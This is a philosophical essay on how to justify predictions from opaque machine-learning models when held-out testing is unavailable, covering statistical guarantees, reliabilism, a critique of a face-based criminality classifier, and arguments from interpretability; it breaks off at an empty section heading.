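# Justifying predictions from black-box machine-learning models when no statistical test can check them

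## What a statistical check needs, and where it cannot be run

A machine-learning model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs by a rule that no programmer wrote. Its developers collect examples, and a procedure called training searches for a rule that fits them. People now act on the results of models that read medical scans, score loan applications, forecast the weather and predict the shapes of proteins. Many of the most accurate models are black boxes, meaning that people can see the inputs and outputs but cannot follow how the model gets from one to the other.

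This raises a problem in epistemology, the study of knowledge and the reasons for belief. What makes it reasonable to believe a prediction when nobody can say how the model arrived at it? Philosophers call whatever makes a belief reasonable its justification, and they distinguish this from what merely causes the belief, since a slick interface or a run of lucky hits can convince people without giving them a good reason. People usually justify a prediction statistically, by arguing that a model that did well on cases with known answers will probably do well on the next ones. This is a very good justification where it applies, but it has conditions that some predictions don't meet. For those predictions, people have looked for justification in the reliability of the process, an understanding of the model, explanations produced afterwards, independent evidence, and the people and institutions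 that stand behind the model.

### Training and opacity

The developers of a spam filter have thousands of emails, each labeled "spam" or "not spam", and want a function f that labels new emails correctly. A deep neural network provides a very flexible family of candidate functions. Numbers representing the email pass through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and an offset, and passes on the sum, typically after replacing a negative sum with zero. The weights start out random. The training program runs a batch of emails through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the labels, works out whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error, adjusts all the weights accordingly, and repeats with the next batch. After many rounds, the developers freeze the weights, and the resulting function is the model.

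A person can work out what a small network does. For example, a network might take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. One hidden unit computes max(0, x₁ + x₂), another computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), and the output is the first minus twice the second. Checking the four possible inputs by hand shows that the output is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network with a billion weights does the same kind of arithmetic, and its developers can inspect any weight, but they cannot follow what the weights do together.

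Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, traces this to how networks are trained. Developers choose the type of network, the learning algorithm and the data, but not the weights, so they do not wholly determine how the network solves the problem. Inspecting the weights after training helps little, because they interact in nonlinear ways and the abstract properties that many networks come to represent do not map neatly onto single weights.

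The standard definition of opacity comes from an older debate about computer simulations. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know every epistemically relevant element of the process. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person could not know all of these elements, given the kind of being the person is. Opacity on this definition is relative to a person. A bank teller who types an applicant's income into a loan-scoring program and the engineer who maintains that program need to know different things about it, so it can be opaque to one of them and not the other.

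Humphreys said little about which elements matter. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, read them as the steps of a justification. A person may then have no access to the steps, perhaps because the machine generates and discards them too fast, or may have all the steps but be unable to check them in the time a human has. Developers of deep networks mostly face the second problem. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, instead distinguishes knowing which algorithm a system carries out, knowing how the code realises that algorithm, and knowing how the code ran on one occasion with particular hardware and data. Philosophers of deep learning also separate how a network changed during training from what it picked up on in the data, because understanding one does not necessarily mean understanding the other.

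None of this yet shows that opacity makes beliefs less justified. Humphreys himself points out that philosophers have long argued over whether the user of a scientific instrument must know what happens between input and output to know that the display corresponds to something real. Many people read thermometers without knowing any thermodynamics. In machine learning, the held-out test is the main reason to think that users don't need to know how a model works internally.

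### The held-out test

The procedure is simple enough to write down as a recipe.

1. Fix the population, here the emails that the filter will meet in use. The filter's accuracy is the probability that it gives the correct label to an email drawn at random from that population.
2. Draw a batch of emails at random from the population and get people to label them.
3. Split the batch at random into a training set and a test set, and lock the test set away.
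4. Do anything at all with the training set. Train a hundred networks and throw ninety-nine of them out.
5. Run the one survivor on the test set, once, and count its mistakes.

The split matters because a score on the training set doesn't by itself show how well a model will predict new cases. An online textbook chapter, Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification*, describes an extreme case, a program that stores every training example with its label. It scores 100% on those examples and can only guess at the rest. Deep networks are flexible enough to come close to this. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, note that a network trained on pure noise will fit the noise very well and then fail on the next sample. The drawback of the split is that developers can't use the examples kept back for testing to find a better model.

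How far can the test score stray from the true accuracy? Abu-Mostafa (2012), in *Is Learning Feasible?*, a lecture at Caltech, pictures a bin full of marbles. Each marble is a possible case, green if the model gets it right and red if it gets it wrong. Nobody can see the whole bin, but anyone can draw N marbles independently and count colours. Hoeffding's inequality, a result from 1963, limits the risk that the handful misrepresents the bin:

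P(|test accuracy − true accuracy| > δ) ≤ 2 exp(−2Nδ²)

Here δ is the largest discrepancy the tester will tolerate. With 1,000 test cases and a tolerance of five percentage points, N = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, so 2Nδ² = 5, and 2 exp(−5) is about 0.013. This means that at most about 1.3% of random draws would give a measured accuracy more than five points from the true one. If the filter labels 940 of the 1,000 emails correctly, its true accuracy is between 89% and 99% unless the test set was one of those draws. Halving δ takes four times as many cases for the same bound. By the textbook's calculation, a tester needs roughly 15,000 cases to be 95% confident that the true error rate is at most one percentage point higher than the measured one.

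For justification, the most important feature of the inequality is that it has no term for how the model works internally. The same bound covers a deep network, a list of handwritten rules and a person who is good at spotting fraud, provided that each was fixed before the draw. So where the conditions hold, someone who knows nothing about the mechanism can still have a sound reason to expect about 94% of its labels to be right.

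Even then, the test has two limits. First, the 1.3% describes the procedure before a sample is drawn. The sample actually drawn may be unrepresentative, and Grote and colleagues stress that such a sample can mislead badly. Second, accuracy is an average over the population. If 2% of the emails are in Welsh, a filter could get every one of them wrong and still score 98%. The test therefore justifies confidence about the next random email much better than about the next Welsh one.

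Abu-Mostafa's coin example shows why the test set should be used only once. A fair coin has about a 0.1% chance of coming up heads ten times in a row. If 1,000 fair coins are each tossed ten times, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will do so. Anyone who then picks out that coin as gifted makes the same mistake as a developer who tries many models on one test set and reports the best score. For M models fixed in advance, the limit on the risk rises to 2M exp(−2Nδ²). With 1,000 cases and a five-point tolerance, testing twenty models instead of one raises that limit from 1.3% to 27%. With a hundred models it exceeds 100%, so there is no longer any guarantee.

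The problem gets worse if developers look at each score before designing the next model, because information about the test set then leaks into the design. How much worse depends on what they see. According to *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026), if a public test tracks the best score so far on a fixed number of criteria, the test set needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. But if the number of criteria also grows logarithmically, the required size grows with the square root of the number of submissions. For 10,000 submissions, the logarithm is about 9 and the square root is 100. The textbook says such worst cases may be too pessimistic about ordinary practice, but still advises consulting a test set as rarely as possible.

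### Six ways to lose the guarantee

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give three conditions that together justify inferring a model's expected error on new cases from its test score. The test data must be independent of the model, so none of it can have been used in training, for instance. The cases must be independent draws from a single distribution, and there must be enough of them. Each condition can be relaxed slightly, though this usually widens the margin of error. Someone must also know the correct answers, which machine-learning researchers call the ground truth, because an error is a mismatch between the model's output and the correct answer.

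Sometimes no one ever learns the correct answer against which to check a prediction. The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva detects far more particle collisions than anyone could store, so software discards most of them. Creel reports that it keeps 100 out of 600 million each second, and describes physicists' plans to let deep networks do the sorting. Once a collision is discarded, no one can find out whether it held something new. Even if a laboratory kept a random sample of the rejects, the sample would probably contain no unknown physics, and someone would still have to recognise any that it did contain. An image of a black hole reconstructed from radio signals has a similar problem, because there is no better picture to compare it with.

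More often the answers exist, but for cases that differ from the ones the model will be used on. Grote and colleagues give the example of COVID-19, which mutated until many of its early symptoms lost their predictive value. If a model diagnoses the disease from symptoms, and its training and test sets both come from the first wave of patients, a random split won't reveal the problem, because both sets share the same early symptoms. Hoeffding's bound still holds for this model, but for a population that no longer exists. Such a difference between the cases in training and testing and the cases in use is called distribution shift, and people can only find out how much accuracy a model loses to it by measuring.

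An election happens only once, so if a model gives a candidate a 70% chance and the candidate loses, the model may still have been exactly right, because events with a 30% chance do happen. With N = 1 and δ = 0.5, Hoeffding's bound is about 1.2, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1. The forecaster can pool this election with forty earlier ones and score the model on all of them. But pooling assumes that the elections are alike in the respects that matter, and that assumption has to be supported by knowledge of politics.

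Some errors are also too rare to count. Suppose an automatic braking system completes 1,000 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^1000, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 0.003. The result is therefore compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a failure rate of 0.3%. For a fleet that brakes a million times a day, that would mean 3,000 failures daily. In general, zero failures in N trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3/N, so ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure.

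Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, finds a similar limit for calibration, the agreement between a model's stated confidence and the share of its predictions that prove correct. If the expected number of errors in the labelled sample (the number of cases multiplied by the error rate) is below about 1, no method can detect a miscalibration as large as the error rate itself. Better models are therefore harder to audit, because a lower error rate requires more labelled cases.

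A prediction can also change the outcome it predicts, which machine-learning researchers call performativity. If an epidemic model forecasts a surge, the government may order a lockdown that prevents it. The forecast then turns out to be wrong, though it might have been right if the government had ignored it. Testing the model on past epidemics cannot show whether it would have been, because its forecasts had no influence on those epidemics. Performativity also affects financial models, since traders who act on a forecast move the price.

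In the last case, the test data were already in the training data. Large language models learn from text on the scale of the whole public internet, and Grote and colleagues wonder whether such a model can be tested on unseen data at all. If a model scores well on a professional exam whose questions and answers have been online for years, the score may reflect skill, memory or both. Writing new questions after training has ended helps, as long as they aren't old questions reworded.

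More time and money can fix some of these failures. Fresh labelled cases fix contamination, and they fix distribution shift until the distribution shifts again. A large enough sample can measure rare errors, though it may be larger than anyone can afford to collect. Neither time nor money makes a test possible for a single event or for a truth that nobody will ever observe. Contamination and shift are more dangerous because they are harder to notice. The tester still gets a plausible accuracy figure, while someone with no ground truth at all knows they haven't measured accuracy.

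### What unlabelled cases can and cannot do

Even where labels are missing, inputs are usually plentiful. For example, a hospital may hold many scans of patients who never had a biopsy. But a score computed from the scans alone cannot replace labels, whether it comes from averaging the model's stated confidence, running the model several times and counting how often its answers agree, or having a second model check the first one's answers.

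Suppose a model has classified 10,000 scans as showing a tumour or not, each with 90% confidence. It might be correct for 9,000 of the patients, or for only 5,000. The scans, classifications and confidence figures could be identical in both cases, with the only difference being which patients have tumours. Any estimate of the model's accuracy computed from the scans and outputs would then be the same in both. An estimate of 90% would be correct in the first case but 40 points too high in the second, while an estimate of 70% would be 20 points off in each. No way of computing the estimate from this data can guarantee an error of less than 20 points.

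Wang's Theorem 7 makes this argument for calibration error, and covers every signal derived from the model without the true labels. Wang puts the unavoidable worst-case error at one half for a broad class of models. That figure should not be taken literally, because the second world in the proof has accuracy exceeding stated confidence by the same large margin everywhere, and when a model is 90% confident, its accuracy can exceed its confidence by at most ten points. The two-worlds argument doesn't depend on the figure, since it needs only two possible worlds that match in everything the tester can see and differ in the truth.

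It is also a worst-case result, so Wang's claim that self-evaluation provides zero information about calibration sounds stronger than it is. In practice, confidence is often a decent guide to correctness. In Wang's own experiment on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of about 14,000 questions, the confidence of three language models rose and fell with their accuracy, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.95. But for two of the three, confidence had no statistically significant relationship with the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy. Wang could measure this only because MMLU has an answer key. Anyone applying the finding to questions without a key has to assume that the models behave the same way on them.

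Every method that estimates a model's accuracy from unlabelled data relies on an assumption to rule out the case where the data look the same but the predictions are wrong. The hospital might assume that scans relate to tumours in the new patients as they did in last year's patients, who had biopsies. If two models agree, it might assume that they would not make the same mistake, which is doubtful when they learned from the same data. Such assumptions can be sensible, but the hospital cannot justify them from the unlabelled scans.

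The model's weights are the same in both worlds, so even a person who understood every one of them could not tell from them alone which world the patients were in. Understanding the model could help only when combined with some knowledge of the disease, for instance that tumours really produce the feature the network responds to. Solving the problem of opacity therefore does not automatically solve the separate problem of missing labels. If no held-out test is available, and no score computed from the model's own outputs can replace it, what else could justify believing the prediction?

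## The view that a reliable process is enough

On one view, a prediction is worth believing if it comes from a process that is usually right. Epistemologists call this view reliabilism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), Alvin Goldman first set out its best-known form, process reliabilism, in 1979. Goldman held that a belief is justified if the process that formed it tends to produce true beliefs. The believer doesn't have to know how the process works or have an argument that it is reliable.

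Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, borrow an example about two birdwatchers who both believe that a bird on a branch is a pink-spotted flycatcher. Both are right, but the novice is guessing and the expert recognises the bird. Only the expert's belief is justified, even though the expert can't describe what went on in their brain. A network that labels bird photographs correctly nearly every time is much like the expert. Smart and colleagues suspect that most people who rely on machine learning are already reliabilists about it without having thought about it.

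A process can succeed once without being reliable. In Goldman's espresso example, a bad machine may make a good cup by luck, but tomorrow's cup is more likely to be good if today's good cup came from a reliable machine.

### From Goldman to computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek adapted the view to computer simulations and called the result computational reliabilism. It holds that a person's belief is justified if it results from a reliable computer simulation. Goldman required no reasons to think that the process is reliable, which leaves unexplained why scientists spend so much effort testing their software. Durán and Formanek therefore still let a scientist believe a result because a reliable simulation produced it, but they require anyone who calls the simulation reliable because it passed a test to have grounds for trusting the test. Those grounds will rest on further methods,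 and Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain of methods ends.

Durán and Karin Jongsma applied the view to medical AI in 2021, and Durán extended it to algorithms in general in *Beyond transparency* (2025). By Durán's definition, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable. A reliable algorithm produces true outputs most of the time, where Durán uses "true" loosely to mean adequate for the purpose at hand. This requires people to have specified, coded and maintained the algorithm with the help of various "reliability indicators".

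"Most of the time" can refer to a frequency or a propensity. Durán's unpublished manuscript *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism* treated reliability as a frequency, the share of outputs that turn out well. The 2025 version treats it as a propensity, a tendency that an algorithm can have before anyone uses it, as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. The choice matters a good deal for predictions that no test can check, although Durán thinks it makes little difference. A new model forecasting a one-off event has no frequency of success, but it could still have a propensity to succeed. However, nobody can observe a propensity directly.

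The definition alone therefore gives limited help with an untestable prediction. It implies that belief in a reconstructed image of a black hole is justified if the reconstruction method is reliable, but the original question was whether the method is reliable. Any practical help has to come from the indicators.

Durán sorts these into three types. The most familiar is technical performance, which includes accuracy, error handling and the treatment of data. For example, a hospital can compare a model's forecasts of how a disease will progress with the records of earlier patients who had the same form of it. Bad engineering is evidence against reliability. The software of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, was poorly tested and had cryptic error messages, and its faults caused patients to receive overdoses of radiation.

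Another type is scientific practice, meaning the expertise and accepted theory that go into an algorithm. Durán's example is BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data and research papers using a graph that links diseases, genes and drugs. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used it to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment. Durán imagines a twin system that recommends the same drug from patterns in data alone, with no biology built in. Researchers would not be justified in believing the twin's recommendation until clinical trials supported it and they could fit it into what they know about the disease.

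The remaining type is social acceptance, which Durán calls the social construction of reliability. It includes debate, replication and setting standards for how much error a field will tolerate. For example, after the baricitinib proposal, other doctors objected that the drug might block the body's interferon response and expose some patients to other viruses. The proposal's team largely accepted the concern, agreed on limits to the drug's use, and kept testing it.

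No single indicator guarantees reliability. Durán and Formanek ranked their indicators, placing mathematical checks of a simulation's code above expert opinion, which can be idiosyncratic. Durán acknowledges that his later account doesn't rank or weight the indicators, or give a rule for resolving conflicts between them. So two careful people could look at the same indicators and disagree about whether an algorithm is reliable enough to believe.

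### The argument from medicine

The strongest reason to take reliabilism seriously is that people already accept it elsewhere. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, and pharmacologists didn't work out how it relieves pain until the 1970s, but people who took it for headaches in the meantime still seem to have been justified. In 2019 the ethicist Alex John London defended opaque models by comparing them with medicine. London argued that doctors often lack a good theory of why a treatment works, so they rely on methods that establish whether it works, above all clinical trials. By the same reasoning, establishing that an algorithm works should be enough to justify using it.

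The comparison with aspirin does show that understanding a mechanism isn't always necessary. But a clinical trial is itself a statistical check, because it records whether patients recover. The history of aspirin therefore supports belief in opaque things that people have tested much more than belief in predictions that no one can test. Even for models that can be tested, the parallel with drugs is imperfect. Grote and colleagues point out that a trial of a diagnostic model should measure whether doctors make better decisions with it, and that such trials raise methodological problems that drug trials do not.

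Scientific instruments are a better parallel for untestable cases. When Galileo reported moons around Jupiter in 1610, there was no settled theory of how a telescope worked. Nobody could travel to Jupiter to check, but people could test the telescope on distant ships and towers. Some contemporaries replied that it worked on Earth but gave false images of the heavens. This was a reasonable worry at the time, and observers with other telescopes gradually answered it.

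Indicators could be useful here because people can collect them even when they can't check the outputs one by one. A team that reconstructs images from radio signals can verify its code and test whether it recovers a known shape from simulated signals. Modellers can also use what Durán and Formanek call robustness analysis, building several different models and looking for results they share. In their example, researchers compared two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, and the other represented populations connected by travel. If both predict the same course for the epidemic, that prediction is less likely to be an artefact of either design. However, the researchers gave both simulations the same starting conditions, so both could still be wrong in the same way.

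Sometimes a track record seems to be enough. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind model that has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. Comparisons with experimental data indicate that a high fraction of its predictions are very accurate, and Beisbart thinks it fair to say that people are justified in believing the next one. Most of those structures have never been checked, so this is a belief about untested outputs, and a sensible one as long as the next protein resembles those on which the model has done well. (How often accuracy does carry over in this way is an empirical matter.)

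### A classifier for criminal faces

Durán's main example is a model that had an impressive score but that nobody should have believed. In 2016, the computer scientists Wu and Zhang announced that machine learning could tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (Wu and Zhang, 2016) reprints the original study with a reply to its critics. Wu and Zhang collected 1,856 ID photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55, without beards or scars. They classed 730 of the men as criminals, including 330 wanted suspects, and the other 1,126 as non-criminals. They cropped the photographs to the face, converted them to greyscale and trained four kinds of classifier. The best was a deep neural network, which they trained on nine tenths of the photographs and tested on the remaining tenth, repeating the process until each tenth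 had served as the test set.

The network classified 89.51% of the photographs correctly. A program that called every man a non-criminal would have got 61%. Wu and Zhang also reported a score of 0.9540, which is the area under a curve. Durán misreads it as meaning that the network was right about 95% of the time. The network gives each face a number, and the user picks a threshold above which a face counts as criminal. Lowering the threshold catches more criminals but also flags more non-criminals. Plotting the share of criminals caught against the share of non-criminals flagged at every threshold produces the curve. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen criminal gets a higher number than a randomly chosen non-criminal. Guessing would give an area of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

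The two measures can differ widely. If every criminal in the set scored between 0.3 and 0.4, and everyone else scored below 0.3, the area under the curve would be exactly 1. With the threshold at 0.5, the classifier would still classify every man as a non-criminal and be right 61% of the time. The mistake doesn't affect Durán's argument, which doesn't depend on whether the accuracy was 95% or 90%.

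To address the suspicion that their classifiers had merely memorised the photographs, Wu and Zhang randomly assigned the labels "criminal" and "non-criminal" to the same faces and reran their experiments. Average accuracy fell to 48%, and they concluded that only a real difference between the two sets of faces could explain the original result.

The control is weaker than it looks. A classifier trained on random labels, like one trained on pure noise, should do no better than chance on held-out photographs unless test data have leaked into training. Chance performance is therefore good evidence against a leak. But shuffling the labels also breaks their connection to everything else about the photographs, including where they came from. The control would have come out the same if the original network had ignored the face and detected the source of each photograph instead.

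The source of the photographs was a serious problem. The criminals' photographs were government ID portraits supplied by the police, and the others came from the internet, mostly from the websites of companies such as estate agents and law firms. Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020) point out in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* that any consistent difference between the two sources therefore matches the labels perfectly, and a neural network will exploit it. They found the same flaw in a later study by other researchers that reported 97% accuracy. In that study, all the "criminal" images were printed mugshots digitised with the same model of camera, while the "non-criminal" images were photographs of live people taken with various cameras.

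Wu and Zhang did try to rule out traces of the camera by adding visible random noise to the images. The network's accuracy fell to 76.88%, still well above 61%. They also trained three classifiers only on the positions of points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, and these scored between 79% and 84%. So the camera probably wasn't the whole explanation. But the corners of the mouth also move with expression, and a man posing for his firm's website may well look happier than one sitting for a government portrait. Wu and Zhang's students found composite images of the non-criminals "somewhat more relaxed". Wu and Zhang also concede that they couldn't control for social class, and that accuracy would probably have dropped if they had.

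Durán rejects the classifier for different reasons. Accuracy doesn't establish truth, because Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the planets' positions well but was wrong about how they move. Developers can also manufacture accuracy through their choice of data and settings. Above all, the network had no connection with anything known about crime. What counts as a crime depends on laws and circumstances, and Durán argues that a prediction made without reference to psychology, sociology or law has no scientific grounds, "however accurate" it may be.

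Bowyer and colleagues illustrate this with five imagined photographs of the same man, taken before he has ever considered a crime, after he has decided on one, after he has committed it, after his conviction and after his release. Whoever builds the classifier has to decide which photographs show a criminal, and no answer makes sense unless faces reveal a person's destiny or change when the person breaks the law.

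The words "however accurate" are a problem for Durán, though. If a reliable algorithm is one whose outputs are mostly true, then an algorithm that identified criminals correctly in nearly every case would be reliable, and by Durán's definition its outputs would be justified even if no criminologist had been involved. Durán seems to treat the link to established science as both evidence of reliability and a separate requirement. If it is only evidence, enough good evidence of accuracy could outweigh its absence. If it is a separate requirement, a reliable process is not enough.

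The first reading fits the case better. Wu and Zhang measured accuracy on photographs from two sources, and they had no evidence that it would hold for two men photographed by the same office. The classifier had therefore never been shown to be reliable at telling criminals from non-criminals. Background knowledge about faces and crime was a good reason to suspect this before anyone had traced the photographs, and such suspicion may be even more necessary when a prediction can't be tested at all.

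### Reliable over what range?

A process is reliable only over some range of cases, and reliabilists disagree about which range matters. Some look at how a process performs across all its uses (what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls global reliability), and others at how it performs in situations like the one at hand (local reliability). Smart and colleagues give the example of dragonflies, which find water by the polarised light it reflects. This method usually works, but it fails around oil, which polarises light even more strongly, so dragonflies land in pools of oil and get stuck.

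Whether an image classifier counts as reliable depends on the range of inputs considered. It can receive any grid of pixels, including pure static, and nearly every classifier would be unreliable over that whole range. Yet the same classifier might be excellent on ordinary photographs. As Grote and colleagues summarise his view, Buijsman argues that a process only needs to be reliable over a local range of cases similar to the actual one, provided the range is wide enough that a correct output is not an accident.

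The face classifier shows how much depends on this. Wu and Zhang calculated what would happen if someone used it on Chinese men in general, taking 0.36% of them to be criminals. They assumed that it would flag 89% of the criminals and 7% of everyone else. The chance that a flagged man is a criminal is then

(0.89 × 0.0036) / (0.89 × 0.0036 + 0.07 × 0.9964) ≈ 4.4%.

They offered this calculation to calm critics who feared that the police would use the classifier, but it also creates a puzzle for reliabilism. About 93% of all the classifier's outputs would be correct on the same figures, because it would correctly clear most of the innocent. The classifier therefore meets Durán's definition by producing true outputs most of the time, even though more than 95% of its accusations are false. Anyone assessing a belief that a particular man is a criminal has to look at the reliability of accusations,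 which Durán's definition doesn't require.

A reliabilist can reply that this only calls for describing the process more carefully. Durán already accepts that algorithms may be reliable in one place and not another, as with IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations came close to the judgement of local doctors. The reply is fair but incomplete. To use Buijsman's version, someone must decide which cases are similar in the ways that affect whether the model makes mistakes. People can find out which similarities matter by trial and error when there are answers to check, but otherwise they have to rely on what they know about the subject.

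### Who vouches for the indicators?

Grote and colleagues argue that two of the four sources of reliability that Durán and Formanek listed, a history of successful use and the judgement of experts, count only if the surrounding practice is sound. Machine learning tends to unsettle such practices. For example, legal scholars and philosophers still dispute how much weight a judge should give to an algorithm's estimate that a defendant will reoffend. If the experts are unsure how to use a model, their acceptance of it is poor evidence that it is reliable, and computational reliabilism may then presuppose the reliability it was meant to establish.

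Bowyer and colleagues mention Cesare Lombroso, a criminologist who believed that some people are born criminals and that their bodies show it. A panel of Lombroso's followers might well have found Wu and Zhang's classifier scientifically sound, and it would have met the standards of theory and social acceptance as well as accuracy.

Durán would presumably reply that all indicators are provisional and that science corrects itself. This worked quite well in the baricitinib case, since critics spoke up and laboratories could run further tests. But self-correction requires evidence that can reveal mistakes. Drug researchers eventually get that evidence by seeing what happens to patients. A field that can never compare its predictions with outcomes can go on approving of its own methods for a long time, so the objection keeps most of its force there.

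### When the expert and the model disagree

Suppose a specialist examines a patient and recommends one treatment, but a neural network that can't explain its recommendations suggests another. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) draws on Durán and Jongsma to describe the obvious reliabilist advice, which is to follow whichever is more reliable. Hatherley objects that people often don't know which is more reliable. The answer may also depend on whether they compare the two across the whole population, in one town, or among patients with a particular disease, and there may be no good reason to prefer one of these comparisons.

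Even an agreed comparison can be less useful than it sounds. Suppose a doctor and a model each answer the same yes-or-no question about 100 patients. The model is right for 92 patients and the doctor for 90, and they disagree on ten. Exactly one of them is right in each disagreement, so the model must be right in six of those cases and the doctor in four. The model is therefore right only 60% of the time in the cases where its advice could change the doctor's answer.

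The problem gets worse when developers retrain a model to keep up with changes in the patient population, as they often do. Hatherley notes that the model may then give a different diagnosis for a patient identical in every relevant way to one it diagnosed the month before. The newer version may be better on average without being better in this case, so the doctor has to reconcile two diagnoses from the model with their own.

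A reliabilist could fairly say that this criticism asks too much. A theory of justification can explain what would make a belief reasonable without settling every dispute, and if nobody knows which source is better, perhaps it is reasonable to withhold judgement and order another test. Hatherley accepts that deferring works where one side is demonstrably more reliable, but thinks such cases are rare. That may change as models improve, but the difficulty of deciding which patients to compare would remain.

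### Justified beliefs and justified decisions

Smart and colleagues accept that reliability can justify belief in a model's output, but argue that it doesn't settle how anyone may act on that output. They discuss COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a prisoner is to commit another crime and whose scores can influence whether someone stays in jail. They argue that such a decision needs moral justification, which requires that the person affected can contest it and that someone is accountable for it. A prisoner can't present extenuating circumstances to a risk score. Smart and colleagues therefore want human procedures around the model, a "moral wrapper", to provide the moral justification.

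Smart and colleagues accept reliabilism about belief, and their argument only limits what the view can be used for. They blame this limit in part on opacity, which seems only partly right. A one-line formula based on age and previous convictions would be easy to read, but it would also ignore extenuating circumstances. In either case, the court has to give the prisoner a chance to be heard. But a prisoner who wants to argue that the score is wrong will usually need to know what went into it, and they can't learn that from a good record over thousands of other prisoners.

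## The view that the model itself must be understood

Some philosophers and computer scientists think that people need to understand a model, at least in outline, before they can reasonably believe its predictions. A track record covers only the kinds of cases that people have checked, and understanding the model might help with the rest. Supporters offer a theoretical argument about what makes any source of information trustworthy, and they advise building models that people can read.

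### Instruments, experts and deep networks

Scientists believe many things because an instrument displayed them or a colleague said so, without checking for themselves. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, concludes that belief in a deep network's output can't rest on the same grounds.

Some instruments, such as Geiger counters, rely on a physical process. When a radioactive particle passes through the gas in the counter, it frees an electron, which frees more electrons, and the device registers the charge. Users don't have to know the physics, but they need good reason to think a causal process links the reading to the thing measured. Other instruments, such as computer simulations, carry out a procedure based on theory. A simulation of a double pendulum is trustworthy because mathematicians understand both the equations and the method of approximating their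 solutions, and a person could in principle do the same calculations on paper.

Deep networks don't fit either description. No law of nature ties a network's output to a tumour the way one ties the height of mercury to temperature. The network does carry out a procedure, and its developers can write down every multiplication, but they don't know what principles the procedure is based on or when those principles stop applying.

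The comparison with experts fails for a similar reason. A physicist may believe a theorem because a respected mathematician vouches for it, even if the physicist can't follow the proof. Duede thinks this is reasonable only because a proof exists that other mathematicians can evaluate. Even if there are reasons behind a deep network's outputs, nobody can access them to evaluate them.

Duede considers a network's own test record insufficient to justify its predictions. Training can produce many networks that have the same test score but behave differently in use. Real-world data may also have "fat tails", meaning extreme cases are much more common than in a bell curve, and a test sample may miss many of them.

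Fat tails matter less than Duede suggests. As long as each answer is simply right or wrong, Hoeffding's inequality holds whatever the distribution of cases, so fat tails don't widen the margin of error on average accuracy, though they can hide rare and very harmful mistakes. Duede's point about equally good networks is stronger, but it applies mainly when the cases in use differ from those in the test.

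A critic can also ask why calibration was enough for early thermometers but isn't enough for networks, since a network with fixed weights is about as consistent as mercury. Perhaps the best answer is that a thermometer responds to one quantity, so its users can find its limits by testing it up and down the scale. A mercury thermometer, for example, stops working below about −39°C, where mercury freezes. An image may contain a million pixel values, and nobody can try enough combinations to find a network's limits. But this is a difference of degree, and a network with five inputs would be much more like a thermometer. Grote and colleagues also mention work by their co-author Emily Sullivan, who argues that people can assess machine-learning models in much the same way as simulations.

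Duede accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, but concludes that the justification must be of a new kind. Grote and colleagues complain that he doesn't say what it would look like, apart from better tools for interpreting networks. Duede's argument therefore gives a reason to doubt some familiar justifications, but it doesn't establish that understanding the model is the only one left.

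### What a test score takes for granted

Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, makes the stronger claim that nobody can plausibly assess a model's reliability without some understanding of it, because every estimate of error rests on assumptions. Infinitely many models fit any set of data, and they give different predictions for the next case. For example, two functions can both fit all 10,000 labelled scans in a dataset, yet one gives "tumour" for a new scan and the other gives "no tumour". Anyone estimating how uncertain the prediction is must first decide which rival models to take seriously.

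In established sciences, researchers mostly agree on which rival theories to consider, because good theories make few assumptions and cover many phenomena. Scorzato measures a model's complexity by the length of its assumptions when stated in terms of measurable quantities, and considers a model more interpretable the shorter that statement is. Researchers haven't found a few simple rules that determine what a deep network will learn regardless of its starting weights and other details, so the statement has to include all those details, which may mean billions of numbers. Because so many other networks are equally complex, it is hard even to define the margin of error.

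The requirement of measurable quantities prevents a complex model from being passed off as simple. Without it, anyone could describe a classifier of cats and dogs in one line, as "answer 'cat' if the final score is below 0.5", by hiding the whole network inside "the final score". Scorzato excludes such scores because an imperceptible change to a picture can move them from one extreme to the other.

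Nobody can retrace the millions of operations in a large physics simulation, but a few equations determine them all, and Scorzato thinks understanding those equations is enough to meet this demand. He also accepts deep networks wherever someone can check their outputs independently, and says only that complexity makes a judgement of reliability less plausible.

Short assumptions can still be false. Scorzato points out that physicists tested Newton's laws for over two centuries before discovering that they don't always hold. The laws are about as readable as a model can be, but physicists couldn't tell from reading them where they would fail. The laws' simplicity helped afterwards, because it is easier to see what to replace in a theory with few assumptions than in a network with a billion weights.

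### A score that fits on an index card

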